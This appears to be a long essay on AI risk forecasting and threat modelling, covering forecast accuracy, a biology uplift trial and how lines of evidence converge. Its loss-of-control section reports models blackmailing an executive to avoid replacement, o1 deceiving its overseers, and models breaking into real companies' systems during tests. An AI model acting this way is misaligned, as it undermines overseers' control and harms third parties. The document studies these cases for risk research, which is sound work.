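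A newer criticism, which matters more for AI, is that the accuracy score treats the seed questions as independent even when their answers share a cause (Calleo 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). If ten seed questions ask about next year's scores on different AI tests, one technical advance could raise every score. A well-calibrated expert might then miss all ten because of a single surprise, and the formula would count ten separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. For three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

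### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI progress that later occurred.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
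| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much less progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The four results are closer to one surprise than four, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind them all, and someone who misjudged it would have missed every result in the table.

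By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in energy technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in all these cases, so they were more accurate about AI, which changed quickly, but less accurate about clean energy.

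Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may be enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

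The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A trend rule would be much less useful for a threat model, since there are no data points on AI-caused epidemics from which to extend a trend. Even so, experts who forecast next year's test scores should at least show that they are more accurate than a rule that extends the past trend.

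### A threshold that fell early

In the forecasting institute's biology study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. The median expert thought this would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. This was one of 13 possible AI advances in the study, and the median respondent did not expect it until after 2030.

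OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, a few months after the survey and before the study came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. So the experts' forecasts were at least five years too late on an ability they considered important.

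Their current estimate may differ from 1.5%, because an expert who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have pictured a system that was also good at many other things by then. A weaker system that passes in 2025 meets the written condition but lacks the other abilities she had in mind. A second panel, which the institute surveyed after August 2025, put the chance of a similar event in 2028 at 0.3%, although AI had already passed the test.

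The two panels are only roughly comparable. The earlier one had 46 experts and 22 generalists, and the later one had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The first study counted epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The second counted outbreaks from a deliberate or accidental release that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, give a higher figure. Unless the panels differed greatly, the later answers suggest that passing the test worried experts less than the earlier study had predicted.

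### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The institute convened the second panel to forecast the results of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, which wanted to know whether language models' good written answers help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual biological safety filters. The participants were not taught the techniques and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

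The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four people with language models completed all three, as did five without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares this result with the panel's median forecasts.

| | Without language models | With language models | Ratio |
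|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Hong and colleagues also overestimated success when they planned the trial, assuming rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

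Because so few people succeeded, the trial is much less informative about the effect of the language models. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated the benefit on a typical task at 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, the models probably helped a little and almost certainly did not triple success.

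Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of both success rates, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is to learn. But the ratio between their two forecasts is closer to the pooled estimate than either other group's ratio in the table. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups could also be due to chance. An analyst needs the ratio to estimate how much AI multiplies the risk, and the success rate to estimate how many people could build a weapon at all. The virologists' forecasts would have misled her about how many people could build one.

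The forecasts are also weaker evidence of superforecasters' skill than they first appear. Superforecasters tend to expect little change, which hurt their accuracy when AI won at mathematics and helped it when beginners failed in the laboratory. A single trial can't distinguish good judgement from habitual caution that happened to suit the question.

The group with language models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But the participants' records suggest why models that did well on tests helped so little overall. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't tell they were wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

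Newer models may change this, but later studies have mostly tested people on written tasks. In 2026 Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them. The same year, Anthropic gave 33 biologists with doctorates a planning exercise. Those with access to its models scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Reviewers did not judge even the best plan fully workable. Neither study shows whether a beginner with a 2026 model would succeed in the lab. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

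### What the panel did with the result

Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's outcome and saw one another's answers. Of these 65, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

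These changes are small for such a large surprise, but they are defensible because the outbreak question covers laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about either. The forecasters did think the trial was relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of participants succeeded with newer models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%.

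The forecasts also drew closer together after the first survey, in which the middle half had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues credit both the trial result and the exchange of forecasts for the narrowing. Only the trial result is new evidence about the world, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the study's design.

The panel may have relied too heavily on one small trial. When asked about a repeat in 2026 with updated models, the median forecaster expected 7% of participants to succeed with language models, and the middle half of answers fell within a narrow range, from 6% to 7.5%. In a trial of this size, one extra success would raise the rate by 1.3 percentage points, and the observed 5.2% is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 13%. If models' usefulness in the laboratory has improved as much as their test results, these forecasters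 could repeat the mistake of 2022.

### Too low on tests, too high on usefulness?

More recent forecasts of test performance have also underestimated progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measures the length of a task by the hours a person would need to do it. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

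On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result covered more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December and exceeded the public's forecast. The question closes at the end of 2026, so this is a partial result.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. One revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were poor, since good forecasters change their minds when they learn something. But if the panel keeps revising in the same direction, its members could have anticipated some of the change and should have made it earlier.

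Other forecasts don't fit the pattern. Epoch AI's review showed that participants in one yearly survey were mostly right about 2025 scores on tests of AI research skills. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the survey's forecasters underestimated a practical effect, the growth of AI companies' revenue, and overestimated how much public attention AI would get. These participants followed AI closely and were looking only a year ahead, which may explain their better record on tests.

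Over periods of several years, forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests it takes on a computer. They have been too optimistic about some changes that depend on physical work, including clean hydrogen, carbon capture and beginners' laboratory skills. This evidence is too narrow to support the general claim that experts underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its effects. There are only a few cases of each kind, and several share a cause.

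Two forecasting errors affect biological risk estimates in opposite directions. Expecting AI to acquire a dangerous skill later than it does makes the risk in the next few years look too low, while overestimating how much the skill helps an attacker makes it look too high. The errors may partly cancel, so correcting only one could make an estimate worse. For example, a modeller who brought the date forward after o3 passed the virology test, but kept the predicted jump in risk to 1.5%, would have corrected only the timing.

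### From next year to the next century

Forecasting tournaments suit questions that produce quick feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The tournament results support this, since participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of each long-run risk.

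Given this finding, a regulator can't settle the dispute about extinction by adopting the views of whoever did best on questions about 2025. Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods, though. A score based on 38 questions includes a lot of luck, which would hide a weak relationship, and nobody knows which long-run estimates are correct.

Waiting for results would do little to show which catastrophe forecasts are more accurate. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, their Brier scores after a year without one differ by about 0.0002. The first expert's forecast implies a 97% chance of ten years without such an epidemic, and the second's implies 86%, so even that outcome would be only weak evidence for the first forecast over the second.

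An expert's good record on short-term questions can still justify trusting her on questions of the same kind. If her ranges for next year's test scores contain the actual scores about as often as she says they will, an analyst has grounds to use her ranges for the year after. The record can also help check single steps in a threat model. The Active Site trial couldn't measure the chance of an epidemic, but it showed that one step, a beginner learning to do the laboratory work, was harder than most forecasters had assumed.

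A larger trial with current models would be the most useful next test. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. They could use fewer if they made the intermediate steps the main measure, since many more participants reach those. They could also include people with some training, whom threat modelers might consider more dangerous than complete beginners.

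Modellers could also write seed questions for other steps. A ransomware panel might forecast how many criminal groups will be caught using AI next year, what share of victims will pay, and how quickly firms will repair a newly discovered flaw. The answers are less likely to share a single cause than the answers to ten questions about test scores, and the questions resemble the quantities in the model. The analyst should publish the forecast of a simple trend rule next to the panel's. If the rule is more accurate for several years, she should use it for that quantity and ask the experts only about quantities without a trend.

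AI systems can now help with forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about coming events. It is still unclear how well they do on conditional questions, such as how much an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Much of AI risk modelling consists of conditional questions, which are hard to score because only one of the possible conditions occurs. A randomised trial avoids this problem by testing both conditions. In Active Site's trial, half the participants used language models and half did not, so researchers could check the forecasts for both groups.

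## When do separate lines of evidence support the same AI threat model?

A randomised trial can test a single step of a threat model but not a whole catastrophe, so analysts also look for convergence, where different kinds of evidence point to the same answer. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, benchmark scores and investigations of real attacks both indicate that AI systems can carry out many of the steps. There is much less evidence about how much extra damage this causes. For loss of control, laboratory experiments and accidents in 2026 both indicate that AI systems sometimes overstep their limits to finish a task. But several of the accidents shared a cause, and all fell well short of catastrophe.

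### Why agreement can be evidence

Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance that AI lets unskilled criminals break into well-defended firms. A test that is four times as likely to come out positive if this is true as if it is false would raise her estimate to 50%. A second such test would raise it to 80%, provided that its mistakes have nothing to do with the first one's. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, set out the rule behind this. The likelihood ratio (LR) of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. When two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, their ratios multiply:

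LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂).

Stegenga and Menon argue that methods can go wrong together even if they use different materials or rest on different theories. Many philosophers have assumed that either difference makes methods independent enough. Stegenga and Menon describe how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s became convinced that bacteria contained a structure called the mesosome. The biologists had preserved their samples in several ways and had seen mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes. Biochemists purified them, and work on their function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts of the way researchers prepared the bacteria.

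A small chance of a shared fault can remove most of the benefit of repeated testing. The table below uses invented numbers. Each test gives the right answer 80% of the time when there is no shared fault, and the last column adds a 10% chance that an unnoticed fault makes every test come out positive.

| Results so far | Analyst's estimate with no shared fault | With a 10% chance of a shared fault |
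|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 positive | 50% | 42% |
| 2 positive | 80% | 55% |
| 3 positive | 94% | 57% |
| 10 positive | Over 99.99% | 33% |

If the analyst knows about the possible fault, ten positive results should leave her less convinced of the hypothesis than one. Even if the hypothesis were true, ten tests that are each right 80% of the time would all come out positive only 11% of the time, so a perfect run suggests that something is wrong with the tests. Stegenga and Menon show that more positive results can lower confidence even when the methods use different materials and rest on different theories. They don't require methods with nothing in common, which scientists probably never have. Two microscopes can safely depend on the same well-established optics, but it is risky for methods to share an assumption that could easily be false.

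### When the evidence assumes the conclusion

Peter Kosso, whom Douglas cites on independence, examines a different connection, between a hypothesis and the theory used to interpret the evidence for it. His *Observation* (1998) suggests that scientific theory may influence every observation, but that a test can still be fair if that theory isn't the one being tested. A biologist who studies cells through a microscope relies on a theory of lenses, and her beliefs about cells can't affect whether the lenses work.

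According to Roush's *Testability and the Unity of Science* (2004), Kosso would check harder cases by dividing a theory into the part that helps produce the evidence and the part that the evidence supports, then asking how far the truth of one depends on the truth of the other. Roush thinks this demands too much, because two claims about the world can be connected without making a test circular. Her concern is whether anyone uses the hypothesis as a reason to trust or distrust the evidence for it.

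AI researchers can easily fail this weaker requirement too. Someone who wants to show that AI helps criminals may cite AI systems' high scores on hacking puzzles. The scores support her claim only if success at puzzles carries over to real networks, which is much of what she is trying to show. An investigator who blames AI for a break-in because it happened unusually fast has already assumed that AI speeds up attacks. A second researcher who cites both the puzzle scores and the investigator's report appears to have two lines of evidence, but each depends on assuming part of the conclusion. Records of the criminals' exchanges with an AI system would be better evidence, because an investigator can read them without assuming anything about how much AI helps.

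### Why agreement among climate models proves less than it seems to

Climate scientists have long compared the results of many models, which often agree. Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considered whether agreement makes a prediction likely to be true, whether it should make scientists much more confident in the prediction, and whether it makes their evidence more secure if one of their assumptions fails. A prediction shared by every model would be likely to be true if there were good reason to think that at least one of the models was accurate on the question. But for interesting predictions about the future climate, Parker concluded that agreement among the models of the time supported none of the three inferences, a result she called "disappointing".

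Climate modelling teams build on the same physics, sometimes reuse one another's code, and leave out many of the same poorly understood processes. They also built their models without trying to cover the full range of reasonable assumptions between them. Counting the models that agree therefore adds little to the case for global warming. These limits don't undermine that case, which also rests on basic physics and temperature records.

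The philosopher Dethier attributes the problem to the reliance on agreement and expects that the same models would be more informative if scientists used them in other ways. Counting the models that agree can miss a lot. In an invented case, three models estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted fraud at $11 million, $12 million and $13 million, while three others estimate $9 million, $60 million and $90 million. Only the first three all agree that the damage exceeds $10 million, but the second three give a regulator more reason to fear a large loss. Agreement is more informative when the possible answers exclude each other, such as when the question is whether AI raises or lowers damage.

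In the paper that followed their workshop, Jackson and colleagues nevertheless want AI risk modellers to build several models of the same risk. They suggest that a model for deciding whether a system has crossed a safety limit may need a different design from one for choosing between safeguards. They also expect agreement between models with different assumptions to justify more confidence. Parker's work suggests that it does so only if the assumptions the models share are well supported.

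Their case for learning from disagreement is stronger. If two models share nine of their ten assumptions but their estimates differ by a factor of twenty, the modellers know which assumption to investigate. This works even when the models are far from independent.

The workshop paper also points to Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models with a better record of prediction. Weather forecasters have used it to produce well-calibrated forecasts with narrower ranges. AI threat models have no record of predicting catastrophes, so their weights would mostly reflect the modellers' opinions of one another's work.

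### Two frameworks with common parts

The workshop paper compares two ways of building a model. SaferAI's scenario-based framework follows one kind of attacker through a chain of steps and ends with a sum of money. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. The network's main output is the probability that a risk has reached a level such as "high" or "intolerable", so that a company or regulator knows when to act.

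A very small network might concern phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving up a password. All the figures are invented.

| AI system writes expert-quality messages? | Firm has a strong email filter? | Chance that an employee gives up a password |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 2% |

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI system writes at this level, and that half of all firms have strong filters. The overall chance of losing a password is then

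(0.6 × 0.5 × 30%) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 10%) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 10%) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2%) = 14.4%.

If testers confirm that the system writes expert-quality messages, the figure rises to 20%. A regulator who had set a limit of 15% would then act. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If a firm loses a password before anyone has tested the AI system, the probability that the system writes expert-quality messages rises from 60% to 83%.

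A scenario model can include defences too, but the network makes it easier to see how they interact with the AI system's abilities. The network becomes unwieldy as it grows. An outcome that depends on ten yes-or-no quantities needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

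The two frameworks have much in common, though they look different. Both use the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to organise attack steps and treat Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, as a source of evidence about AI systems' abilities. Both fill gaps with expert elicitation, and the threshold paper by Jackson and colleagues lists the IDEA protocol, which SaferAI follows, among the suitable methods. That paper also builds on SaferAI's cyber models, which it cites as an example of Bayesian networks in use. Members of both teams then wrote the workshop paper together. The two teams could still question different experts.

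If both frameworks gave the same estimate for one attack, that would help rule out mistakes in how either team combined the steps. It would not show whether Cybench scores are a good guide to real attacks. The shared catalogue is less worrying for attacks that people direct, because MITRE based it on what attackers have done. But it could mislead both teams if AI systems find routes that no human attacker has used, since neither team would have a name for the missing step.

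### Ranking safeguards without knowing the total

Jackson and colleagues argue in their workshop paper that agreement about which safeguard works best may matter more for a decision than an accurate estimate of total expected damage. The invented ransomware attack shows why such agreement is often possible. Its expected damage is a product of several quantities, so a safeguard that halves one of them halves the total, whatever the others are. Suppose faster software updates would halve the attackers' chance of getting in, better backups would cut the damage from each attack by 30%, and network monitoring would cut the chance of taking over by 20%. Faster updates would then reduce expected damage the most, even if the starting estimates were wrong.

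| Yearly saving | Original model | Ten times as many criminal groups | Ten times as many groups, most with stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage without the safeguards | $31.5 million | $315 million | $315 million |
| Faster updates | $15.8 million | $157.5 million | $31.5 million |
| Better backups | $9.5 million | $94.5 million | $94.5 million |
| Network monitoring | $6.3 million | $63 million | $63 million |

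The first two models' damage estimates differ by a factor of ten, but both models rank the safeguards in the same order. A security team with money for one safeguard could choose faster updates without settling how many criminals there are. But if faster updates cost $50 million a year, the team would need to know the total damage, because the updates would be worth that price only in the second model.

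In the last column, where four-fifths of break-ins use stolen passwords, faster updates prevent only a tenth of break-ins and drop from first place to last. The first two columns rank the safeguards in the same order, but that is weak evidence about the world, because any two teams that multiply the same steps and make the same assumptions about what each safeguard does will get the same ranking. A security team learns more if a model with different routes into the network also ranks faster updates first.

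### Cyber misuse from four directions

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether AI makes cyberattacks worse: benchmarks, trials with people, investigations of real attacks and records of losses.

Benchmarks come closest to real attacks when the AI system has to navigate a simulated network on its own, as it does in the "cyber ranges" that the UK's AI Security Institute uses. Even these tests don't show how much the system would help a criminal.

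Trials with people address part of this. Companies and outside evaluators measure how much better beginners do at a hacking challenge with unrestricted access to an AI system. In the Active Site biology trial, good written answers did little for beginners' success in the laboratory, so it is worth testing whether people can use the answers. But unlike real attackers, volunteers don't risk prison or choose their own victims.

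Investigators can study people who use AI in real attacks. The threshold paper by Jackson and colleagues opens with two campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of entry points, collected passwords, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group let AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic's own account adds that the group tried to break into roughly thirty targets and succeeded with only a few, and that the AI system sometimes overstated what it had found.

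These cases show that the steps can work on real organisations, which no benchmark can show. They are weaker evidence of how common such attacks are. Both reports come from one company, which sees only the attackers it catches using its models. Neither report shows how many organisations the same people would have attacked without AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate some threats because the companies that publish them sell protection.

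Records of losses cover many more attacks but rarely show what caused them. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper, damage estimates vary widely between sources, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether an attacker used AI. Other causes can also hide AI's effect. Chainalysis (2025), a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, as police broke up large gangs and more victims refused to pay. If AI had raised payments by 10%, nobody could have detected the effect from those totals. Full-year figures for 2026 won't appear until 2027 and will have the same weakness.

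| Part of the threat model | Benchmarks | Trials with people | Investigated attacks | Recorded losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the technical step | Strong | Some | Strong for the steps observed | None |
| People can use it to succeed | None | Strong for people like the volunteers | Some | None |
| More criminals attack, or attack more often | None | None | Weak | Weak |
| AI raises total damage | None | None | Weak | Weak |

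The evidence converges in the first row and, to some extent, in the second. A benchmark designer and an investigator reading an attacker's logs are unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement that AI can scan a network or write working malicious code is strong evidence that it can. No strong evidence of any kind covers the last two rows, which contain the quantities on which SaferAI's experts disagreed most.

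A modeller who counts sources for the threat model as a whole could easily miss a lack of convergence. A chain of four steps with one source for each has four sources, but no two of them support the same step. If any one of them is wrong, the chain breaks at that step.

The evidence on total damage may become weaker. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks that did not involve AI to become harder to find as criminals build AI into their ordinary tools. If analysts can no longer find such attacks to compare with AI-assisted ones, trials that keep AI from half the participants may become the only way to measure uplift.

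### Loss of control in the laboratory and outside it

A threat model for loss of control might begin with an AI system that ignores its operators' wishes in order to finish a task. It then gets access to outside systems, hides what it is doing, resists attempts to stop it, and finally causes damage that people can't reverse.

Laboratory experiments have tested several of these steps in invented settings. Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025) gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, 2024) found that after OpenAI's o1 had worked against its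 overseers in a simulated task, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

Critics can reply that the experimenters designed the scenario to elicit harmful behaviour and that the models may have recognised it as a test. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't settle the objection, because what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

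The 2026 accidents happened on real systems. Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

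The experiments and these accidents together support the first step of the threat model. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The accidents also provide evidence the experiments could not, because the victims were real companies with their own defences.

The two kinds of evidence differ on concealment. Deception appeared in the laboratory, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The lack of concealment fits a threat model of careless systems better than one of systems with secret plans. Suppose that a system with secret plans would try to hide half of its break-ins, while a careless one would hide none. Four open break-ins would be 16 times as likely if the systems were careless, assuming the four cases are independent. If they were in effect one event repeated four times,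 the ratio would be only 2.

Anthropic's four cases had a common cause. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A model that believed its instructions had some reason to think breaking in was harmless. The cases are therefore good evidence of what can happen when testers make this mistake, but much weaker evidence of how a model would behave if it knew its targets were real.

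Whether the Google and Meta incidents count as two further confirmations depends on how their tests went wrong. If their testers had also left a connection open, the incidents would mainly show that several companies had made the same mistake, perhaps because they had copied similar test designs. If a model had got out of a properly sealed environment, that would be evidence about a different and more worrying step. Even if the tests had different faults, the models' behavior could have a common cause, because all three companies train their systems to persist until they finish a task. This kind of shared cause would make the threat model more credible, since the systems that customers use get the same training.

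The laboratory experiments and the accidents also share a weakness, because nobody knows whether the models thought their situations were real. Suspecting a test may even have had opposite effects. A model that thinks it is being tested may avoid blackmail because it expects the testers to disapprove, but break into a network because it expects them to want that. Neither body of evidence shows the last two steps in real conditions. The accidents involved no long struggle to keep a system running, and nobody has seen one cause irreversible harm.

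### Two arguments for a gradual catastrophe

In some threat models, catastrophe comes from several harms together rather than from a single attacker or runaway system. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes harms that make one another worse. His model depends on three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lower wages; these will interact so that their combined effect is much worse than the sum of the separate harms; and the result will be bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), in which AI-caused disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse.

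Bales writes that he and Kasirzadeh use different framings and different evidence, and that the case for taking a family of threat models seriously is more robust as a result. His claim is limited to whether such models deserve study, and he says he is trying to show only that his scenario is plausible enough to explore. Two philosophers reaching a similar worry by different routes does support that claim, because the worry is then less likely to depend on one person's choice of words or examples.

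Their agreement is much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. Both arguments depend on harms compounding, and evidence that each harm exists doesn't show that they compound. Suppose that disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment would separately cause 10, 20 and 30 units of harm. Better evidence for each figure would confirm a total of 60, but could not show that the three together cause 100. Bales also leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as improving cyber defence, because he is interested in how things could go badly. Another writer who made the same choice would probably reach a similar conclusion whether or not it was true.

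When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, he described language models' hacking skills as rudimentary and suggested that better skills might let more people attack on a larger scale. The campaign against 17 organisations later that year makes his first claim more credible, but the interaction between harms still needs its own evidence. Researchers could look for it in places that have suffered two of the harms at once, for example by asking whether a cyberattack on a hospital does more damage where false health stories have already made people distrust official advice.

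### Making agreement harder to reach by accident

The simplest improvement is to have two teams model the same attack without seeing each other's work. They would need to agree beforehand on what they are estimating, such as yearly losses to American firms with fewer than 100 employees, so that their results can be compared. Everything else, including the list of attack steps, should be up to each team. This conflicts with another suggestion in the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, that modellers might reuse standard parts to save effort and make comparison easier. Standard parts are useful for most work, but two models made from them will share any faults in those parts. A regulator with money for two models could ask for one built from standard parts and one built from scratch.

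Each team should also publish the source of every figure, so that readers can count a report only once if both teams used it. The workshop paper recommends a similar record of assumptions, but to help modellers notice when new events have made an assumption out of date.

Predictions need to be made before the results are known. The threshold paper by Jackson and colleagues suggests testing a Bayesian network by checking whether it would have predicted the two campaigns of 2025 from earlier data. This is worth doing, but people who know about the campaigns may unintentionally build a network that predicts them. The paper also suggests comparing a network's output with the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but those results are among the network's recommended inputs. If modellers have already used them to set the probabilities, a good match shows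 only that the network reproduces what they put in.

*Partial validation* avoids both problems if researchers do it in the right order. The workshop paper proposes using randomised trials to check single parts of a risk model, and comparing the results with the model's estimates before using them to update the model. Before a trial with beginner hackers, for example, each modelling team would publish the success rates it expects with and without AI. Once the teams have used the results to correct their models, they need a new trial for the next check. Researchers should also test some pairs of consecutive steps together, since a model can be right about the average success rate for each step but wrong about how often the same attacker completes both.

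Loss of control requires a different experiment, because nobody should test it by giving an AI system access to real companies' systems. Testers could set up their own decoy systems that appear to belong to someone else. They could then randomly vary what they tell the model, saying in some runs that everything is simulated and in others that outside systems are real and off limits. They could also leave the route out of the test environment open in some runs and block it in others. If the false briefing explains Anthropic's accidents, break-ins should become rare when the model is told that the outside systems are real. If break-ins continue at nearly the same rate, the briefing was not the main cause, and testers would have stronger evidence that the models prioritize finishing the task over staying within their operators' limits.

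## Can a probability for an unprecedented catastrophe be more than opinion?

Nobody can rerun history to see how often AI destroys humanity, the way testers can repeat an experiment with decoy systems. A probability for that event is therefore a statement of belief. It can still be well or badly supported, because critics can check whether it follows from its premises and researchers can gather evidence on some of them. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out such premises and estimated the probability at about 5%. Twelve people who reviewed his argument gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

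### Nothing to count and no theory to calculate from

A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, calculating from a trusted theory, or appealing to her own judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Counting requires a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate. An insurer might compare a driver with drivers in the same city or drivers of the same age, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice could change the estimate by about 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

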